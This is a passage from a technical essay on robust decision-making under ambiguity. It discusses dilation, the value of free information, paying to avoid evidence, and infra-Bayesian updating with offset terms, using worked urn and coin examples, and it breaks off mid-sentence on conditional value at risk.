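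Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, rule out this pattern with a condition they paraphrase as "not all news can be bad news". If a bet will be worth at most c after every possible observation, it must be worth at most c beforehand. Prior-by-prior updating violates this condition. In an example close to theirs, a bet pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions is blue, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is green. If the coin and the ball are independent under each of the agent's priors, the bet is initially worth half a dollar. After either coin result, the bet depends on a single colour and its worst-case value is zero.

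Gul and Pesendorfer remove the drop by changing both the updating rule and the initial valuation. In their theory, a coin that lands before anyone draws the ball does not hedge the uncertainty about the urn, so the bet is worth less than half a dollar from the start. If the ball is drawn first, the bet is worth the full half dollar. Their agent never wants to commit in advance, but it cares about the order in which it learns things even when it has nothing to decide in between. It also marks down a bet that wins exactly half the time, whatever the urn contains. That seems a serious drawback to someone who accepts the maxmin rule for one-off choices, since under that rule there is no uncertainty about the bet's odds.

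Dilation can also do harm in an ordinary market where nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, model traders who prefer one consumption plan to another only if every prior favours it. These are not maxmin traders, and prior-by-prior updating does not reverse their preferences. But when news dilates their probabilities, the range of prices at which the market can clear suddenly expands. Prices may then move, and the traders may revise their plans. The initial allocation was efficient, meaning that no change could have helped one trader without hurting another, but the new one may not be. The market stays efficient if traders also keep their existing plans until they find an alternative that every prior favours.

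### Why free information cannot hurt an expected-value maximiser

An agent that expects every answer to be bad news can protect itself by not asking. For an agent with a single probability distribution, not asking would never be an improvement. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in a 1967 note, responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Savage included one in his 1954 book.

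Good's agent chooses an act j, whose payoff u_ij depends on which hypothesis H_i is true. It may first make a free observation with possible results E_k. If it chooses without observing, its expected payoff is

max over acts j of ( sum over results k of V_jk ), where V_jk = sum over hypotheses i of P(H_i) × P(E_k | H_i) × u_ij.

If it observes first, conditions on the result and then takes the best act, its expected payoff is

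sum over results k of ( max over acts j of V_jk ).

The second quantity is at least as large as the first because it uses the best act for each result, while the first must use the same act for every result. The two are equal only if a single act is best for every result.

The doctor's test illustrates the proof. Each entry in the table is the part of the average payoff that comes from patients with that result.

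| Act | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Wait | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Without the test, the doctor can only choose a row, and the better row is worth 8. With the test, she can take the larger number in each column, which gives 1.5 + 7 = 8.5. A free test is therefore worth 0.5 per patient. The test will lead to a worse outcome for some patients, since the theorem concerns only the expected payoff before the result is known.

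The theorem assumes that learning leaves the payoffs unchanged. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel you are reading. This information spoils the book, so it is not free in the relevant sense. Good's agent must also be certain that it will update by conditioning. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can require an agent that is uncertain about this to turn down free and relevant information.

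A sophisticated robust agent may have no such uncertainty. It knows exactly how it will update and what it will then choose, but its problem is that it disapproves of that choice.

### Paying not to know

Good's conclusion still holds for a robust agent that can commit to a plan. The agent can ignore free information by acting the same way after every observation, so the information only adds to the plans available. Adding plans cannot lower the best worst-case value. Information can therefore hurt a robust agent only when the agent cannot rely on itself to carry out the plan it likes best.

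In the version of the urn where yellow pays 1, a sophisticated agent foresees that it will bet on black if it hears "not yellow", so hearing the announcement leaves it with a plan worth 7/12. If it can bet without hearing the announcement, it will choose red, which is worth 2/3. It will therefore pay any fee below 1/12 to stay ignorant, and the same amount for a way to bind itself, such as an irrevocable instruction to bet on red. An agent that can toss a coin after the announcement foresees a plan worth 5/8, so it will pay at most 1/24.

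This problem requires only that a decision follow an announcement, not that anyone exploit the agent. It arises because the agent foresees that the announcement will change its mind. A naive agent would not foresee this, so it would willingly listen.

Ignorance and commitment have the same value here only because the best plan doesn't depend on the announcement. In the Monty Hall variant, the best plan is to switch to whichever door the host leaves closed, which is worth about 2/3 when the cost ε is very small. An agent that sees the host's choice and conditions every prior on it gets about 1/2, and an agent that doesn't see it gets 1/3. An agent that updates this way would therefore rather see the opened door than not, but it would also pay up to about 1/6 to commit to switching.

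In an example from Bradley and Steele, an agent will pay nearly the full value of a bet to avoid information. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent knows nothing about how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin determines which urn a marble is drawn from. The agent can accept a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 1/2 under every prior, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's worst-case value is then −1, and the agent declines it whichever urn it is. A sophisticated maxmin agent will therefore pay any fee below 1 to avoid being told.

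Each prior on its own still obeys Good's theorem. Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by treating the prior set as a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White is sure they are all in urn Y. If Mrs. Black were in charge, she would find out which urn it was and bet only on X, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Mr. White would do the same with Y. But the committee judges each option by its most pessimistic member, so it will decline the bet after either answer and receive nothing. Both members foresee this. They agree that the information is valuable, but because neither will control how the committee uses it, both would rather pay the fee and have the committee bet in ignorance.

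Bradley and Steele find it hard to imagine that paying to avoid free evidence could be worthwhile, since a sensible person would just ignore evidence they found unhelpful. An agent that ignored the identity of the urn would accept the bet and keep its full value of 1 without paying anything. But it would have to accept the bet even though its worst-case value under the updated priors is −1. An agent that updates prior by prior and acts on the result cannot accept the bet, so it will pay not to learn which urn it is.

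Bradley and Steele keep prior-by-prior updating but give up the maxmin rule. Their preferred rule rejects an option only if every prior gives some other option a higher expected payoff. After learning which urn the coin selected, the agent may then either bet or decline. Because that choice is open, Mrs. Black values learning at anything from −0.5, if the agent bets only on Y, to 1.5, if it bets only on X. Paying a fee δ to stay ignorant is worth 1 − δ, which is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than learning. Bradley and Steele prove that their rule never obliges an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits this. However, the rule gives the agent less guidance, since it often leaves several options open.

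### The case against ambiguity aversion

Many economists regard ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, as a rational response to poor information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use anomalies like these to argue that it is not. In their 2008 draft, they borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the decision without adding new facts. People who judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone tend to be embarrassed when someone points out the error. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people with Ellsberg's preferences should be just as embarrassed when they see what those preferences lead to.

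A naive agent ends up with a payoff lower in every state than another it could have had. A sophisticated agent pays to avoid learning. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this agent to a statistician who chooses to ignore some of the available data. They add that this is especially odd because the usual reason for introducing ambiguity was a lack of reliable information, which should make information at least as valuable as it is when the odds are known.

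An agent that carries out its original plan avoids both problems, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein accuse it of caring about sunk costs. In the urn example, suppose it can pay S in advance to raise the payment on yellow from 0 to 1. Its best plan if it pays is to bet on red, which is worth 2/3 − S. Its best plan otherwise is to bet on black, which is worth 1/3, so it pays when S is below 1/3. After "not yellow", it bets on red if it has paid and on black if it hasn't, although the only difference is money it has already spent.

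This charge is somewhat misleading. The agent bets on red because it bought a payment on yellow that hedged the bet, and it would do the same if it had been given that payment for free. But the complaint can be restated without mentioning cost, since the payment on yellow still affects the agent's choice after "not yellow", when it can no longer be collected.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider two good reasons for people to restrict their later choices, and think that neither applies to the sophisticated agent in the urn problem. A player in a game may commit to a move to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because reasoning won't stop the craving. The agent has no opponent, and its set of priors is a mental construct that it made to help it think about uncertainty, so it can change the construct if it leads to choices the agent regrets.

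This is a strong argument against someone who picked a prior set for convenience, but it is less persuasive when the set reflects real limits on what the agent knows. An agent can decide to treat red and yellow as equally likely, but it learns nothing about the urn's contents by doing so. Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that where beliefs come from is an important question, and do not claim to have answered it.

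They also offer a different explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have set those odds, and caution is then sensible. People may carry this habit over to laboratory urns that nobody can manipulate. Switching to black is the better bet against a late bookie. If the urn is fixed, however, this explanation implies that both the switch and the original preference for known odds are mistakes.

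The anomalies do not quite establish that last step. Only a naive agent suffers the sure loss, and only an agent that expects to abandon its plan wishes to stay ignorant. An agent that preferred known odds and carried out its plan to bet on red would avoid both problems. The remaining objection is that such an agent takes into account payments on excluded branches, and defenders of ambiguity aversion dispute whether that is irrational.

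## Offset terms: keeping the value of the excluded branches

An agent that wants to keep its bet on red after hearing "not yellow" must still count the payment on yellow, even though it can no longer collect it. In infra-Bayesianism, each distribution has an offset term equal to the expected payoff from the excluded branches, and the agent adds this term to the payoffs it can still obtain. It can then update after every observation and rank its remaining options as it did when it planned.

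Kosoy and Appel published the rule in 2020 in notation they now call obsolete. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction instead. Gilboa and Schmeidler had described an equivalent rule in 1993 without using offsets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) restates the infra-Bayesian version for problems with finitely many outcomes, which is enough for the urn problem.

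### Building the rule

Prior-by-prior updating loses two kinds of information: how well each prior predicted the observation, and the payoffs on the excluded branches. Restoring only the first kind is not enough. In the earlier example of actions A and B, prior p gave the observation a probability of 0.5, prior q gave it 0.01, and any other observation led to a payoff of 10. The agent planned to take A but dropped that plan after conditioning both priors. If the agent instead leaves each prior's probabilities on the reached branch unscaled, A, which pays 8 under p and 0 under q, is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 under p and 0 under q. B, which pays 4 under both, is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 under p and 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 under q. The agent still chooses B, because its worst-case value is 0.04 and A's is 0.

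| Value after the observation | Under p | Under q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, conditioned | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, conditioned | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, not rescaled | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, not rescaled | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A, not rescaled, with offset | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 + 9.9 = 9.9 | 9 |
| B, not rescaled, with offset | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0.04 + 9.9 = 9.94 | 7 |

Without offsets, the agent still switches to B. Prior q, which gave the observation a low probability, now dominates the decision because its small probabilities make every weighted payoff small. The calculation leaves out the branches that did not occur. Under q, those branches had a total probability of 0.99 and a payoff of 10. The last two rows add their value back as an offset, which is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for p and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 for q. The agent then recovers the values it calculated at the start.

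An a-measure (short for affine measure) packages the two pieces as a pair (m, b). The measure m gives each outcome x a weight m(x) of at least zero, and the weights need not add up to 1. The offset b is a number, also at least zero. If f(x) is the payoff at outcome x, the pair values f at

m(f) + b, where m(f) = sum over outcomes x of m(x) × f(x).

Before the agent observes anything, each prior q in its set is the a-measure (q, 0). The worst-case value of f, written h(f), is now the lowest value of m(f) + b over the agent's set of a-measures.

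To update, the agent needs to know which outcomes the observation allows and what it would have received on the others. Let L(x) be 1 if the observation allows x and 0 if it doesn't, and let g(x) be the payoff on the excluded branches, which depends on what the agent planned to do there. The agent replaces every pair by

(m, b) → ( m restricted to L, b + m((1 − L)g) ).

The restricted measure keeps its weights on the outcomes in L and gives the rest zero weight. The update adds the expected payoff from the excluded outcomes, m((1 − L)g), to the offset.

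The same formula handles noisy evidence if L(x) is the probability that outcome x would produce the observation. In the doctor's example, 15 of every 20 ill patients and 10 of every 80 healthy patients test positive, so L is 3/4 for illness and 1/8 for health. Suppose the doctor thinks the illness rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. After a positive test, the offset is the expected payoff from waiting after a negative test, which is 7.875 at the lower rate and 6.125 at the higher. Treatment adds 1.125 at the lower rate and 1.875 at the higher, for totals of 9 and 8. Waiting adds 1.125 and 0.875, for totals of 9 and 7. The doctor treats because the worst case is 8 with treatment and 7 with waiting. These are also the worst-case values of the two plans before the test.

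### Why the plan survives

The proof of dynamic consistency is one line of algebra:

m(Lf) + b + m((1 − L)g) = m(Lf + (1 − L)g) + b.

The left side is the value of f under the updated pair. The right side is the value, under the original pair, of receiving f on L and g elsewhere. The two are equal for every a-measure in the set, so their minimums are equal too:

new value of f = h(f on L, g elsewhere).

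Suppose the agent's best plan pays f on L and g elsewhere. If the agent preferred some other continuation f′ after the observation, the plan that pays f′ on L and g elsewhere would have had a higher worst-case value at the start, so the first plan would not have been best. Hanany and Klibanoff's definition of dynamic consistency requires this comparison between plans that pay the same on the excluded branches.

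An ordinary Bayesian has a single distribution and so only one offset, which it can leave out because it adds the same amount to every option. A robust agent has a different offset for each prior, and the differences can change which prior is worst. If all the offsets were equal, the robust agent could leave them out as well, provided it did not rescale its measures.

Offsets also prevent the losses from dilation. In the earlier example, an agent with a ticket on heads would sell it for 0.01 after hearing that the coin matched an event of unknown probability a. Suppose it plans to keep the ticket after either answer. When it hears "match", its offset is (1 − a)/2, the expected payoff of the ticket on the branch where the answer is "no match". Keeping the ticket is worth a/2 + (1 − a)/2 = 1/2 under every prior. Selling it is worth 0.005 + (1 − a)/2, which falls to 0.005 when a = 1, so the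 agent keeps the ticket. Its probability of heads is as uncertain as before, but a high offset now compensates for each prior that makes heads unlikely.

### The urn with offsets

In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, the announcement "not yellow" removes the weight of 2/3 − α on yellow and leaves weights of 1/3 on black and α on red. The offset is 2/3 − α if yellow pays 1 and zero if it pays nothing.

| After "not yellow" | α = 1/4 | α = 5/12 | Worst case |
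|---|---|---|---|
| Red, when yellow pays 1 | 1/4 + 5/12 = 2/3 | 5/12 + 1/4 = 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Black, when yellow pays 1 | 1/3 + 5/12 = 3/4 | 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Red, when yellow pays 0 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Black, when yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent bets on red in the first version and black in the second, as it planned. It does not switch to a coin toss either, whose values stay at their initial 5/8 and 7/24. The offsets let the agent distinguish the two versions, which it could not do using only the priors and the announcement.

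The table needs only the two extreme values of α. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update is linear, which means that updating a weighted average of two a-measures gives the same weighted average of the two updated ones. Updating therefore creates no new corners in the set, so a program can store only the corners.

One might hope to achieve the same result with an ordinary set of distributions over black and red, chosen to suit the plan. The urn shows why this doesn't work in general. Let yellow pay some amount g between 0 and 1, and let the agent bet on red with probability p and on black otherwise. Its plan is worth

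(1 − p)/3 + αp + (2/3 − α)g = (1 − p)/3 + 2g/3 + α(p − g).

The worst prior is the one with the most red balls when p is below g and the one with the fewest when p is above g, so the worst-case expected payoff rises with p until p = g and then falls. The best plan therefore sets p = g, so that red and yellow pay the same on average and their unknown proportions no longer matter. When yellow pays 3/4, the agent should bet on red with probability 3/4, which guarantees an expected payoff of 7/12.

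No set of distributions over black and red makes 3/4 the uniquely best choice after the announcement. The agent should bet on red for certain if red is more likely than black under every distribution in the set, bet on black if red is always less likely, and toss a fair coin if the set contains distributions of both kinds. In borderline cases, several probabilities are equally good. With offsets, the agent repeats its original calculation after the announcement and again finds that 3/4 is best.

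This also explains how the offset rule avoids Hanany and Klibanoff's negative result about rules that ignore which options were available. The offset rule also ignores the available options, but it produces a set of a-measures, which generally has no equivalent among sets of distributions. Hanany and Klibanoff's third option, which pays 19/36 on black or red, is worth about 0.646 when yellow pays 1 and 0.308 when yellow pays nothing. It is worse than the planned bet in both versions, so adding it to the menu does not change the choice.

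### Rescaling the values

Values that include the offsets are hard to read as judgements about the branch the agent has reached. A bet on red worth 2/3 after "not yellow" owes much of that value to yellow balls. Kosoy and Appel therefore rescale. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the rescaled value of f is

( h(f on L, g off L) − h(0 on L, g off L) ) / ( h(1 on L, g off L) − h(0 on L, g off L) ).

The subtraction removes the value the agent would be guaranteed even if every payoff after the observation were zero. The division then rescales the result so that a sure payoff of 1 on the branch has value 1. Both steps use the same numbers for every option, so they leave the ranking unchanged.

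In the urn where yellow pays 1, a bet that always lost after "not yellow" would have a worst-case value of 1/4, from the yellow balls. A bet that always won would be worth 1, so the denominator is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Red's rescaled value is (2/3 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 5/9, and black's is (7/12 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 4/9. In the urn where yellow pays nothing, the subtraction has no effect and the denominator is 7/12, so black is worth 4/7 and red 3/7.

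For a single distribution q, the denominator is q(L), the probability of the observation. For a set of priors, it depends on g. It is the lowest probability that any prior gave the observation (7/12 in the urn) if the excluded branches pay 0, and the highest (3/4) if they pay 1. Kosoy and Appel suggest interpreting the denominator as how much is at stake on the branch, given what happens elsewhere, which seems better than calling it a probability.

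The denominator is zero when nothing the agent does after the observation can affect its worst-case value. With a single prior, this happens only if the observation had probability zero, which is also when Bayes' rule fails. With several priors, it can happen after an observation that was quite likely under some of them. Suppose the observation has probability 1/2 under prior p and zero under prior q, and the expected payoff on the other branches is 0.9 under p and 0.2 under q. Whatever the agent does after the observation, its plan is worth at least 0.45 under p and exactly 0.2 under q, so every plan has a worst-case value of 0.2.

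This is a weakness, because the observation has just refuted q, which is the only reason for the tie. An agent that updated prior by prior would have discarded q, since it cannot condition q on an event of probability zero, and would then have done the best it could under p. The offset agent could do the same by breaking ties in favour of options that are better under some prior and worse under none. That would be dynamically consistent, but the maxmin rule does not require it. Kosoy and Appel instead give the agent several hypotheses, each with its own set, so that a hypothesis under which nothing matters cannot stop the others from affecting the agent's choice.

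Rescaling is also optional. Without it, the weights keep shrinking as observations accumulate, which is inconvenient for calculation but harmless in principle. In later work Appel prefers to leave the values unscaled, because the scaling factor differs between observations and an agent recombining several branches must first undo it.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

In the urn, the agent's priors assign different probabilities to the announcement. Kosoy and Appel's example removes this difference. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in and assigns them no probabilities. In COPY, it receives 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

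| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best of these plans is to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads, the agent cannot favour either environment for having predicted this better, because both gave it a probability of 1/2. Suppose the agent updates each environment separately and ignores the branch where the coin landed tails. Saying "heads" then yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so both have a worst case of 0. The agent has no reason to stick to its plan, and if it says "heads" it ends up matching the coin, a plan that was worth only 0.25.

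The offsets break this tie. On the branch where the coin lands tails, the agent would have said "tails", for a payoff of 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Multiplying these payoffs by the branch's probability, 0.5, gives offsets of 0.5 and 0.25. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails". Because the offset is smaller in REVERSE HEADS, the agent chooses the action that does better there.

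The right answer on one branch depends on what the agent does on the other. Suppose the agent had committed itself to saying "heads" when the coin lands tails. The offsets would then be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" would have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should now say "heads". Offsets help the agent choose the best action given the rest of its plan, even if the rest of the plan is bad.

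Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent does not randomise. They treat a random choice as an action that consults a device in the environment, which might be biased or visible to others. If the agent has a private and reliable source of randomness, it can improve on 0.5. Suppose it says "tails" when the coin lands tails, and "heads" with probability p when it lands heads. This plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5p in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5p in REVERSE HEADS. These are equal at p = 1/4, where the agent guarantees itself 0.625.

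An agent with offsets also keeps this plan after the coin lands heads, because the offsets are still 0.5 and 0.25, and adding them to the payoffs on the branch gives the same two expressions in p. An agent without offsets would choose p = 1/2, which guarantees 1/2 on the branch it has reached. Evaluated from the start, that choice is worth 0.75 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent has a predictable regret of 0.125. Randomisation raises the value of the best plan, but the agent still needs the offsets to follow it.

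### Why a payoff of zero is not neutral

A robust agent that sets g to zero because the excluded branches seem irrelevant makes the substantive assumption that it would have received the worst possible payoff had it observed anything else. For a single distribution, setting g to zero is harmless because any g gives the same updated values after rescaling.

Setting g to zero removes the offsets and restores the tie in COPY and REVERSE HEADS. In the urn where yellow pays 1, the agent then values red at 1/4 and black at 1/3 after the announcement, so it switches to black and loses the same 1/12 as before. In the example of actions A and B, setting g to zero produces the middle rows of the table, where a prior that gave the observation a probability of 0.01 determined the choice.

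The bias in these cases arises because the payoff g affects which distribution sets the minimum. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8. Let e₁ and e₂ be the expected payoffs of some action under the two distributions, conditional on the observation. With g = 0, the agent compares 0.2e₁ with 0.8e₂ and takes the smaller, so the first distribution sets the value unless e₁ is more than four times e₂. With g = 1, the agent compares 0.2e₁ + 0.8 with 0.8e₂ + 0.2, and the second distribution sets the value in most cases because its offset is much smaller. The value thus tends to come from the distributions that gave the observation the lowest probability when g = 0 and the highest when g = 1.

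In general, a prior that made the observation likely lowers the value of an action that pays less than the excluded branches and raises the value of one that pays more. In the urn with g = 0, every action does worst under α = 1/4, the prior that made "not yellow" least likely, and the rescaled values of 4/7 and 3/7 are that prior's conditional probabilities of black and red. With g = 1, every action does worst under α = 5/12, and the rescaled values are those given by maximum-likelihood updating. That is why maximum-likelihood updating preserved the plan when yellow paid 1 and reversed it when yellow paid nothing.

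Prior-by-prior updating doesn't correspond to g = 0 either. It values an action at the lowest conditional expectation over the prior set; call this c. For every prior q,

q(Lf) + q(not L) × c is at least c,

with equality at the worst prior, because this just restates that the expected payoff of f given L is at least c. So h(f on L, c off L) = c. An agent that updates prior by prior behaves as if the excluded branches paid exactly what the action under consideration is worth. After "not yellow", it values red at 3/7 as if yellow paid 3/7, and black at 4/9 as if yellow paid 4/9. It then compares the two numbers, although each rests on a different assumption about the same yellow balls. A dynamically consistent agent uses one g for all its options, namely the payoff it would really have received.

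### Infradistributions and Bayes' rule

Different sets of a-measures can give the same worst-case value to every payoff function. For instance, if a set contains (m, b), adding (m, b + 0.1) never changes a minimum. Kosoy and Appel therefore work with the largest set that gives the same values. They call this set an infradistribution if it gives constant payoffs of 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1, as any probability distribution does. The full definition allows some measures with negative weights, but the agent never needs them to calculate a value.

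An infradistribution contains the same information as its function h, which assigns a worst-case value to each payoff function. Besides a continuity condition, h has two main properties. Raising a payoff never lowers the value, and a mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the same mixture of their separate values. The second property reflects the benefit of hedging. For a single probability distribution, hedging has no benefit and the value of the mixture always equals the mixture of the values.

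The fifth part of Gelb's sequence, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, replaces pairs with contributions, which are measures whose weights add up to at most 1, and counts losses instead of rewards. Missing weight causes no loss, so in terms of rewards it has the same effect as an offset at the best possible payoff. For example, in the urn where yellow pays 1, with α = 5/12, the weights after "not yellow" add up to 3/4, and the missing 1/4 is the offset.

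Several familiar properties of Bayes' rule carry over. If the agent has only one prior q, the rescaled value of f is

( q(Lf) + q((1 − L)g) − q((1 − L)g) ) / ( q(L) + q((1 − L)g) − q((1 − L)g) ) = q(Lf) / q(L),

which is the ordinary conditional expectation, whatever g is. Aryal and colleagues checked that their program behaves accordingly. They gave an infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure and compared it with a standard Bayesian agent on four problems, each with two slot machines of unknown win rates. With the same hypotheses and the same random numbers, the two agents' choice probabilities and accumulated losses coincided exactly.

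Successive updates also combine into one, provided g stays the same. Suppose a prior gives four outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the plan yields 1 on the third outcome and 0.5 on the fourth. If the agent learns first that the fourth is false and then that the third is false, its offset is 0.2 and then grows by 0.3 to 0.5. The reverse order gives 0.3 and then 0.5, and learning both facts at once gives 0.5. The order of the evidence therefore makes no difference, unlike under maximum-likelihood updating.

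The third property concerns an agent that has several hypotheses and can assign probabilities to them, although each hypothesis is itself a set of distributions. The agent values a plan at the weighted average of its worst-case values under the hypotheses. Let wᵢ be the weight of hypothesis i and let Pᵢ be the denominator from the rescaling formula, calculated for that hypothesis alone. After the observation, the agent updates each hypothesis separately and changes the weights to

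new weight of i = wᵢ × Pᵢ / ( sum over hypotheses j of wⱼ × Pⱼ ).

This is Bayes' theorem with Pᵢ in place of the probability of the observation under hypothesis i. The proof only requires adding up the numerators and denominators of the rescaling formula, because the mixture's value is a weighted sum of the values for each hypothesis.

The averaging keeps the agent from becoming indifferent between all plans. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to a hypothesis about ordinary slot machines and 0.05 to one under which anything may happen, including a meteor strike that kills the agent. Every plan has a worst-case value of 0 under the second hypothesis, so the agent chooses as if only the slot machines existed. The second hypothesis also has a P of 0, so it disappears after the first update. If the agent had put all these distributions into one prior set, every plan would have been worth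 0 and it would have had no reason to prefer any of them. Appel notes that a hypothesis under which the agent gets bliss whatever it does would drop out in the same way. A hypothesis under which a few actions keep some value, such as calling one's parents before the meteor hits, would still count, but only in proportion to its weight and to the difference those actions make.

The analogy with Bayes' theorem is limited because Pᵢ depends on g. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to Hanany and Klibanoff's set and to a second hypothesis, that the urn holds exactly 40 black, 20 red and 60 yellow balls, so that "not yellow" has probability 1/2. If yellow pays 1, P is 3/4 for the first hypothesis and 1/2 for the second, and the announcement changes the weights to 3/5 and 2/5. If yellow pays nothing, P is 7/12 for the first and still 1/2 for the second, and the new weights are 7/13 and 6/13. The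 weights differ even though the urns and the announcement are the same in both cases, so to work out the new weights the agent must know what it would have received from a yellow ball as well as what it has observed.

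## What the agent must know to compute the offset

An offset is an amount of utility, so to calculate it, a robust agent must know how much it would have valued the outcomes it can no longer reach, and what it would have done on the branches that lead to them. The agent therefore can't keep its beliefs separate from its wants, whereas an expected-value maximiser that has conditioned on what it saw can use the same probabilities whatever it later decides to care about.

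### Valuing a prize that is out of reach

Suppose the payment for a yellow ball in Hanany and Klibanoff's urn is a bottle of wine, which the agent values at g on a scale where a winning bet on black or red is worth 1. If the agent doesn't randomise, the worst-case value is 1/4 + 5g/12 for a plan to bet on red and 1/3 + g/4 for a plan to bet on black, so red is the better plan if g is above 1/2. After the announcement "not yellow", the agent can no longer receive the wine, but to choose its bet it still has to know whether it values the wine more than half as much as a winning bet.

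Now suppose the agent loses its taste for wine after the announcement. It will keep betting on red if it uses the offsets it stored when g was 1, but it will bet on black if it recalculates them with g = 0. Neither response violates dynamic consistency, which assumes fixed preferences. But recalculating can require information that the update discards. If the announcement had excluded several outcomes with different prizes, the offset would be a single total, and the agent could not tell how much of it came from the wine. An agent that expects its goals to change must therefore keep its original priors and a full record of its observations.

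Payments the agent has already received matter too. Let the wine be worth 1 again, and suppose the agent gets a consolation payment c, between 0 and 1, when it hears "not yellow" and before it bets. An expected-value agent can ignore this payment, since it has the money whichever colour it bets on. The robust agent weights the payment by the probability each prior gave the announcement, 7/12 for one extreme prior and 3/4 for the other. The plan to bet on red is now worth 2/3 + 7c/12 and the plan to bet on black 7/12 + 3c/4, so the agent should bet on black if c is above 1/2. In standard reinforcement learning, a program learns from a reward at each step and can ignore past rewards when it chooses its next action. Aryal and colleagues instead define the payoff over entire histories of actions and observations.

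### A scale and an offset for every extreme point

For each extreme point of the set, the program that Aryal and colleagues wrote stores a probability distribution, a scale and an offset. When the agent starts from ordinary priors and doesn't rescale, the scale is the probability that a prior gave to everything observed so far. In the urn where yellow pays 1, the agent stores the following after "not yellow":

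| Extreme prior | Chances of black and red | Scale | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1/4 | 4/7 and 3/7 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| α = 5/12 | 4/9 and 5/9 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

An agent that updated prior by prior would keep only the chances of black and red. Computing the offset therefore requires two more numbers per extreme point.

Updating never adds extreme points to the agent's list, but combining hypotheses can. If the agent cannot assign probabilities to the hypotheses, it pools their extreme points, so ten hypotheses with two extreme points each give at most 20. If it can assign probabilities, it takes weighted averages that each use one point from every hypothesis, and the same ten hypotheses give up to 1,024 averages. The agent can avoid this growth by storing the hypotheses separately and averaging their worst-case values. A set with a curved boundary has infinitely many extreme points, so no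 finite list describes it exactly.

Calculating the offsets may be much harder than storing them. Suppose the agent will hear ten yes-or-no answers and then choose one of two acts. The answers can come in 1,024 sequences, so there are 2^1,024 plans. After each answer, the agent must know what its plan would have earned if the answer had been different. Appel concedes that real agents do not know their whole policy on the branches they did not take, and treats this knowledge as part of a theoretical ideal. Kosoy conjectured, but did not prove, that a rule that remembers only the current state would lose little if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

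### When one number is enough

Some robust agents need far less memory. Conditional value at risk, a standard measure in finance, is the average payoff over the worst fraction τ of cases. It is also the lowest expected payoff over all distributions that give no outcome more than 1/τ times its original probability. An agent that maximises it is therefore a robust agent, and can reverse its plans like any other.

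Take τ = 1/2 and a fair coin. Tails pays 10. After heads, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 2 or 8 with equal probability. If it plans to gamble, the worst half of cases is the whole heads branch, which pays 5 on average. If it plans to take the sure payoff, the worst half pays 4, so gambling is the better plan. But if the agent sees heads and then considers only the worst half of the cases that remain, it values the gamble at 2 and switches to the sure 4.

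The usual remedy relies on an identity for the conditional value at risk of a payoff X:

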